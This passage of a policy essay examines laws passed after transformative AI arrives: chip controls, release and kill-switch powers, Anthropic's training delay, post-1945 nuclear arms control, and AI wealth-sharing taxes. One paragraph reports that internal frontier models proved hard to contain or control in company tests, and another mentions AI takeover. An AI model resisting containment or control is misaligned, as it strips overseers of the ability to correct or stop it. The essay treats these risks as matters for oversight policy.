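Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power over releases. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Such a law would not make the government much faster than it was on 12 June. Its main value would be to limit a power the government already uses, and it would keep that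 value even if Congress passed it after transformative AI arrived.

### The court rulings on the Pentagon's designation

Limits on a government's power also depend on how quickly courts enforce them. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers unsafe to rely on.

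Courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

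The California ruling shows that a court can examine why the government acted, even when officials cite national security. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, because every developer can influence the models it trains and updates. A government could use that reasoning to pressure a company that refused a demand.

Both rulings concern whether the government may treat a company as a danger to its supply chain, not whether it may force the company to build or run a model against its will. The rulings also came slowly. Conner dates the fight to February, so the California ruling took about six months. If transformative AI gave a government three weeks in which its decisions mattered most, a court would probably not rule on a company's or citizen's lawsuit over those decisions until long afterwards.

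### Why chips still matter after the threshold

A government that can't recall a model may still be able to limit what people do with it, because AI needs chips. Running more copies at once takes more chips, and training a successor takes many more than running a copy. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips (141 gigabytes each), and running the model would take additional memory.

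Suppose a transformative model needs ten chips per copy, and each copy does the work of one researcher. A thief with 1,000 chips could run 100 copies, enough to staff a good laboratory, while a company with a million chips could run 100,000, equivalent to the research staff of a medium-sized country. One copy can often serve several users at once, so the real numbers would be higher for both. Someone with the weights but few chips can still do harm, particularly if one good answer is enough to help build a weapon, but they would struggle to transform an economy or train a better model.

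Miotti and Leicht both argue that large data centres are hard to hide. Only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, so governments can also trace them through manufacturers and sellers. None of this changes when an AI system crosses a capability threshold, so a law on chips can still be useful if it takes effect afterwards.

Controls on chips should also last longer than legal thresholds for training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that companies were turning from ever larger training runs to inference, the computing a model does while it answers. This shift weakens laws that cover models based on the scale of their training. But inference needs chips too, so a government that controls the hardware keeps much of its influence.

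### The November rule on remote access

Under American export controls, Chinese AI companies could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could use them remotely in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, the government may not have to show that remote use is itself an export, the question that made the Anthropic letter so doubtful.

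Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). It is too early to check this forecast, and Moonshot may keep some of its access. If the forecast is right, Moonshot would produce about five major models in five years instead of ten. Over a dangerous period of three weeks, the rule would make almost no difference unless it had already been slowing Moonshot for some time. A chip control can therefore still work if it starts after the threshold, but only slowly.

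Smugglers can also evade the rule. A few hundred chips, unlike a million, fit in an ordinary building. Smuggling that many could let someone run a stolen model, but it would be a poor way to train the next leading model.

An export licence also can't bring back chips that a company has already sold. Those chips keep working for years, and only a government with authority over their location can seize them or inspect their use. But their owner falls behind as newer chips appear, so a ban on new sales has more effect each year.

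Better algorithms let people do more with the chips they have. If the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company that got no more chips but learned about the new algorithms could do 27 times as much after three years. An unrestricted company whose effective compute grew tenfold each year could do 1,000 times as much. The restricted company would fall much further behind, but it could eventually do anything the leader can do today.

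Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a particular ability from spreading. If an old, cheap model could give someone help with a pathogen, chip controls would do little to prevent it. They could matter much more in a race to build successor models, where a company's position depends on how much computing power it has relative to its rivals.

### Models that help build their successors

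The government acted on Fable and GPT-5.6 around the time of their release, but a developer's staff may use a model for months before release, including to help build its successor. A government that examines only models nearing release could spend a month testing one model while the company uses a better, unreleased model to build a third.

The June executive order has this weakness because it gives the government 30 days of access just before a company shares a model with trusted partners. The Commerce Department's letter did apply inside Anthropic, but only to foreign employees, so American staff could legally have gone on using Fable to design its successor. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

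Internal models may now be far ahead of public ones. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models much more powerful than any they had released, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

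OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also paused model launches. Employees' fears do not measure risk, but employees can see the models.

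If companies release fewer of their best models, rules that apply at release will have less effect. The American state laws cover internal use, but only through duties such as reporting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes much stronger federal legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step through a defined process. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees.

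For an order to stop a model to work, the government must also know about the model and the company must be able to stop it. Two bills in Congress address these problems, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The AI Kill Switch Act would make frontier companies keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the most advanced developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. In a three-week emergency, this would leave officials two weeks to act. LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, wants mandatory reporting, more visibility into internal use and clear government powers to respond in place before the next major incident.

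### Anthropic's delay and its likely effect

Some developers are slowing down voluntarily. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay, which moved the start from November to January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

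Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model puts the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive at a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate is small partly because Anthropic delayed one training run while its other research continued. Its staff could still look for better algorithms and test them in smaller experiments, so they could still make much of their usual progress during those six weeks. A waiting period has more effect if a company repeats it for every new model, because its researchers always have to work with older tools. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much later two milestones would arrive.

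| Waiting period for each new model | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3½ to 5 months later |

Amodei recommends the longer wait as an initial legal requirement, which a qualified agency could extend. Lifland's figures for it generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The figures come from a model of a process that nobody has observed, and the group considers them highly uncertain. But they suggest that a short wait for every model would do more than a longer delay to one training run.

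Amodei and the AI Futures Project also measure different things. A six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival even if it postpones dangerous AI by only a few days. The delay also gives Anthropic's security staff a full six weeks more before there are new weights to steal.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators with employee-like access could check this, but a government relying on release dates could not.

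How long a country can delay by itself depends on its lead. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A legally required wait that postponed the second milestone by five months would use nearly all of a six-month lead. Chip controls could allow a longer wait by slowing Chinese companies. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is far longer than any such lead and would probably require an agreement with China.

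The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already make American companies slow down, and that the system would take little time to set up. Lifland would limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, rather than have officials judge whether each model is safe enough. The limit would apply to internal models as well as released ones, and officials wouldn't have to settle a dispute like the one over Fable's jailbreak. But the same chips can switch from serving customers to training a successor within a day, so inspectors would have to see what each company was running on its chips as well as count them.

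## Nuclear law after 1945

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of law that came after a dangerous capability. When the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities in August, no country had a law on such weapons and no treaty mentioned them. The legal response gives some idea of C in the formula above, the value of a law when the technology comes first. Inspectors who had to judge what a company was doing with its chips would also face a problem that American officials first studied for uranium.

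| Law | Date | Time since the first test | States that had tested a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act | August 1946 | 1 year | 1 |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | July 1957 | 12 years | 3 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | 18 years | 4 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | March 1970 | Nearly 25 years | 5 |

### What the scientists foresaw

In June 1945 seven scientists on the bomb project, led by the physicist James Franck, sent a warning to the US Secretary of War. The *Franck Report* (1945) argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome that lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the report.

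Franck's group also suggested that countries could control the weapon by rationing uranium ore so strictly that nobody could make explosives from it, or by keeping "exact bookkeeping on the fate of each pound of uranium mined". International inspectors now keep similar accounts.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, blame secrecy for much of the delay in making nuclear law. Hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project knew about the bomb before Hiroshima, so few people could plan laws for it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr did know and foresaw the danger. In August 1944 he urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate, but Roosevelt came away suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk. An AI company that keeps its best model internal creates a similar obstacle, because legislators can't write rules for abilities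 they don't know about.

### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. They first tried to design an inspection system. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains why they gave up on inspection as the main safeguard.

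Building a nuclear power station and building a bomb involve largely the same work, so an inspector would have to both find a plant and judge its purpose. One plant of a common type would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the people running it, and few experts of that quality would want a career checking other people's accounts. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

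The consultants' solution depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. They proposed an international authority that would own all the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would not have to work out what a national plant was for, because any country running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country could seize all of them if the system collapsed.

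The United States would have to share its knowledge and eventually give up its bombs. The consultants thought it would lose little by doing so. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as their work is usually called, says control would only speed up the loss of a monopoly that was bound to disappear.

Their plan also relied on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel so that the fuel could power a reactor but not a bomb. Other scientists quickly criticised the idea, and it has never worked well enough. Developers who remove dangerous material from a model's training data before publishing the weights are hoping for a similar technical fix.

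President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to a new United Nations commission, Baruch kept the international authority but demanded swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay.

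In December 1946, six months after Baruch proposed his ambitious arms control plan, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none in favor of it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto that ended the plan.

### Why the two sides could not agree

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. One cause was the order of the steps, because Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that this made the Soviets reveal their only two bargaining chips, their uranium and their scientific progress, while the Americans kept a stockpile of bombs and decided whether to continue.

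A fairer order might not have helped much. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to a country that already had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have satisfied both governments.

Also, neither government wanted an agreement badly enough. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. A collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think a deal was possible or desirable. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile.

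Such optimism can prevent a deal, as the model used above for the veil of ignorance shows. A side that sees a probability p of winning everything will accept no less than 100p² percent. Suppose the Americans put their chance of winning an arms race at 90 percent, while the Soviets put their own at 50 percent (both figures are invented). The Americans would demand at least 81 percent and the Soviets at least 25 percent, a total of 106 percent, so no division could satisfy both. If they had agreed on the odds, one could have. American and Chinese leaders could make the same mistake about AI.

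*Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, instead attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would be good for humanity, and recommends making such concessions politically easier. But the Soviet Union also had a military reason to refuse, which more tactful drafting would not have removed. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even much better policymaking would probably have failed, and that success required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two equally strong powers.

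### The American law on atomic energy

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. The Act also made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. Anyone who passed on such secrets to harm the United States could be sentenced to death.

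The secrecy rules came too late to protect some of the most useful information. The government had published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project, on 12 August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet spies had also been collecting secrets since at least 1943. The new rules could still protect later designs.

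The Act, which was meant to preserve the American monopoly on the bomb, also stopped the United States from sharing its work with Britain, its wartime partner. This gave Britain another reason to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

State ownership worked better. The government already owned the main plants, so Congress didn't have to take them from anyone, and private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. But according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the scientists campaigning for international control spent much of 1946 fighting over who would run the domestic programme under the Act, which left them less time to examine the American proposals for it.

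### The treaties that followed

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American and Soviet forces had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the agency much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. The agency owned no mines, and at first it inspected only what countries agreed to submit. But it already had inspectors when diplomats wrote a treaty that needed them, which supports Winter and Bullock's advice to build institutions before writing the rules.

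The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Countries could detect the banned tests from a distance, but checking for underground ones seemed to require on-site inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

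The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did much less to slow weapons development. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, most of them after 1963.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. That date had passed before the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush a test to qualify. By contrast, the EU's grandfather clause for high-risk AI still gives companies a year to launch exempt products. Every other member of the treaty promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections of all its peaceful nuclear material. In return, it can get help with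 nuclear energy. The five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline.

Barnard and Oppenheimer's group had warned against almost exactly this arrangement, in which countries run their own nuclear plants and inspectors check them. They were partly right. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Iraq joined but still ran a secret weapons programme whose scale inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But it remains the only country to build a bomb after joining the treaty as a non-nuclear state, which is a much better record than the group expected.

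### The number of states and warheads

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly since the NPT took effect. Counting Israel, six countries built bombs in the 25 years before the treaty, or about one every four years. Four more have done so in the 56 years since, or one every 14 years, and one of these, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons.

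The treaty was only one reason why fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy had forecast. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, the United States pressed several allies to stop their programmes, and bombs were expensive. Kennedy also made his forecast while arguing for a test ban, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But the treaty gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs in secret, which removed one of the strongest reasons to start building their own.

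The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks armaments, estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, a fall of about 83 percent. Law deserves less credit for this fall than for the slower spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. The stockpile kept growing for 16 years after the NPT took effect, and the deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended, when Washington and Moscow had less reason to fear each other. Treaties then made the cuts easier to verify and harder to reverse.

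### Arms control in 2026

Much of that law has since lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two countries worked on a replacement. By December no negotiations were under way.

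On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. Putin said it set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

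The NPT is still in force, but in May its review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number of warheads available for use rose by about 130 in the year to January, to 9,745. The overall total has been falling because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired weapons, but SIPRI expects it to start rising soon. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

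### How much the late laws achieved

Late nuclear law was clearly worth something, so C was above zero. It worked best on countries that did not yet have the bomb and on tests that others could detect, and it did far less to countries that already had nuclear weapons. The five that tested before 1967 still have them nearly 60 years later, and they also hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. If AI follows the same pattern, late laws might slow the spread of dangerous abilities to more countries and groups, while the first owners keep theirs. That would help against terrorists but do little against a company or government that used an early lead to seize power.

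Luck also affected the result. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so.

If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year (an invented figure), the world would have had a 78 percent chance of avoiding one in the 25 years before the NPT. At 3 percent a year, the chance would have been 47 percent. People looking back today see the same history in either case, so survival is weak evidence that waiting for the law was safe.

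Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the nuclear age is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed how it turned out. They therefore recommend studying how decisions came about instead of relying mainly on the result.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Each additional nuclear bomb needs several more kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which nobody can copy. A thief who steals an AI model's weights can copy them freely, so the nearest counterpart to uranium is the chips rather than the model. But uranium had few other uses in 1946, while chips and AI are already used throughout the economy, so strict controls on them would cost much more.

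AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that it could speed up its own development. American scientists needed seven years to get from the first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If AI does speed up its own development, governments may have much less time than they had with nuclear weapons. At ten times the speed, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 would have lasted five months, and diplomats would have had two and a half years to produce the NPT.

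A self-reinforcing lead in AI could also prevent the balance that made later nuclear treaties possible, because the leader might never face an equal it had to bargain with. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. Once each side could strike back after an attack, additional warheads gained it little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable plateau for AI, where more ability might always bring more power.

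Cheating is also harder to detect with AI. A nuclear test in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can measure, but a company can train or use a model inside an ordinary data centre without any outward sign. The inspectors' problem of 1946, that permitted and forbidden work look alike, is therefore worse for AI. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI was more open than the secretive bomb projects, but this difference has shrunk now that leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

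By 1946, governments had also seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe think that such a visible horror made radical proposals acceptable, and that AI may not produce one in time. The British think tank Chatham House likewise expects binding international rules on AI only once a crisis has made inaction too damaging, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety. It adds that the quality of those rules will depend on what people prepare beforehand. A crisis can lead to such rules only if governments are still able to act afterwards, as they were after Chernobyl but would not be after an AI takeover.

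Private ownership makes AI harder to regulate than nuclear weapons in one way and easier in another. The US government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, while companies own the leading AI models and can lobby or sue to keep control of them. But a government can give a company orders, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. In 1946 no authority could give orders to Truman or Stalin, and the plan to create one failed.

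## Laws on sharing the wealth that AI creates

A late law on sharing AI's wealth could still raise money, because profits arrive every year. If a tax started five years late, the government would lose five years of revenue but could still collect the tax in the sixth. A release rule that started five years late couldn't undo the release of a dangerous model that a company had already published. A late sharing law would, however, face the same problem as late nuclear treaties, which left the first owners with their bombs, because it would have to take something from whoever developed the AI first.

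In the formula above, a wealth-sharing law has a low B, because there is little to share before transformative AI arrives, and potentially a very high C. Its supporters still want legislators to pass it early, because companies give up almost nothing while the profits are hypothetical and may be more willing to agree behind a veil of ignorance.

### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe, who later co-wrote the proposal for an automatability trigger, helped design a contract for sharing the wealth from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The amount depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year, and is calculated like an income tax, with a higher rate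 in each bracket.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets are only illustrative. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). It would owe:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
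- 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion
- 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of the profits. If the company's profits instead equaled a fifth of world output, it would owe about $18 trillion, or 34 percent of them. At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits reached $120 billion, which only a handful of companies have ever achieved.

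O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated the cost of signing. They assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning such profits by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. After allowing for the long wait and the low odds, they put the cost at about $650 million, less than 1.6 times what the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015.

The cost rises steeply as the profits come closer. If the company waited until it had a 50 percent chance of owing the first payment in a year, the promise would cost about $2.4 trillion, more than 3,000 times as much. This assumes the 10 percent discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues use.

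Waiting could also create a legal problem. American directors must act in their company's interests, but courts usually defer to them on donations and judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay for such a small company, but they were reasonable when the board granted them. By the same logic, shareholders would have a better case against a board that signed the clause once the profits were almost certain.

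### Public ownership of AI companies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "American Equity Fund" in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land. The fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. If a company issued new shares to pay this tax, its original owners would hold about 78 percent of it after ten years.

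Altman suggested passing the law early but starting the tax only when the economy had grown by 50 percent. That much growth would take about 20 years at 2 percent a year, but just over two at 20 percent. Legislators would not have to forecast when AI would transform the economy, because the tax would start sooner if growth sped up.

Altman's more recent idea is smaller. He has suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign wealth funds, which are government-owned investment funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake, and told reporters in June that the American public could become "a partner". The White House had released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI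 Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would require any company earning more than $200 million a year from AI to give the government a 50 percent stake by issuing new shares. If the company issued more shares later, it would have to give the government enough of them to keep that stake at 50 percent. The bill also covers data centres, chips and robotics. For developers, it uses a training threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Treasury would adjust every year as training became more efficient. The state AI laws have no such automatic adjustment.

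Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders estimated the first annual payments at about $1,000 per person, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Paying that to about 340 million Americans would take $340 billion a year, which is 5 percent of a $6.8 trillion fund. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from the dividends the companies pay. Private shareholders would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $680 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit yet.

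The public might therefore receive little money until AI profits became enormous, but it would have votes from the start. Seven commissioners would vote the shares and choose directors, who could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. A director might also learn about a powerful internal model well before a state government received the developer's next quarterly summary.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

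A government that owns AI shares also has a financial reason to protect AI companies. If a safety order cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a fifth, the public would lose $10 billion with a 5 percent stake and $100 billion with a 50 percent stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the Sanders bill, worries instead that government directors would slow innovation. The bill's instructions to its directors partly address Zuckerman's concern but strengthen the American Action Forum's objection.

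### Taxes for an economy with less paid work

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. If wages fell from 60 percent of national income to 10 percent, a 30 percent tax on them would raise 3 percent of national income instead of 18. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines what governments should tax instead if AI does most paid work.

They expect two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces, so the government should mainly tax consumption. A constant 25 percent tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, because with the tax, $125 buys only $100 worth of goods. The consumption tax therefore raises money even from someone who lives on AI shares and earns no wages. In their model, the government returns the money in equal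 payments to everyone, which makes the system progressive.

In the second stage, AI systems acquire wealth and use it for purposes other than human consumption, so a sales tax would miss much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a growing resource, because taking too much now leaves less to take later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent.

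This table shows how their reasoning applies to the main proposals. A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word, that a model reads or produces.

| Measure | When it fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public stakes and windfall pledges | Beforehand | They capture later profits without discouraging investment |
| Tax on tokens or robot services that consumers buy | First stage | It is a tax on consumption |
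| Tax on computing hardware or robots | Mainly the second stage | Earlier, it discourages useful investment |
| Tax on land, radio spectrum and unique datasets | Every stage, but more as wages shrink | Owners can't avoid it by producing less |

A tax can therefore come too early as well as too late. A tax on data centres today would slow the investment that is supposed to create the wealth. People who want to slow AI down might welcome this, but Korinek and Lockwood deliberately consider only how to raise revenue.

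Korinek and Lockwood prefer public shareholdings to a surprise one-time tax on existing capital. In theory, such a tax would be better than taxing capital's ordinary returns every year, because nobody can undo past investments to avoid it. But they consider it impractical, because investors who had seen one surprise tax would expect another. They see public shareholdings as insurance, since the shares should earn more just as tax revenue from wages falls if AI replaces workers. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but wages still provide tax revenue.

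This argument works better for shares that a government buys, or that companies agree to give, than for half of every company taken without payment. But buying early isn't necessarily a bargain, because share prices already reflect the profits investors expect from AI.

Governments can also prepare by improving how they collect consumption taxes. European countries already have value-added taxes that could cover AI services, but the United States has no national sales tax, so it would have to set up more of the collection system.

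### Tax proposals in Congress

In August 2026 Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which would tax major AI companies at rates that rise automatically with unemployment. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that while unemployment is 5 percent or less, a company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. The money would create jobs in fields such as housing construction, child care and elder care.

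Anthropic's Amodei has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models. At that rate, $100 billion of revenue would raise $3 billion, enough to pay 60,000 people $50,000 each. Paying five million people the same amount would take more than $8 trillion of AI revenue. The tax could therefore deal with mass unemployment only if AI companies became enormous or the rate rose substantially.

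Linking the tax rate to unemployment avoids the disputes that most if-then clauses cause. But official unemployment figures count only people looking for work. If people who lose their jobs to AI give up looking, the tax may not rise. A recession that AI did not cause could also raise it.

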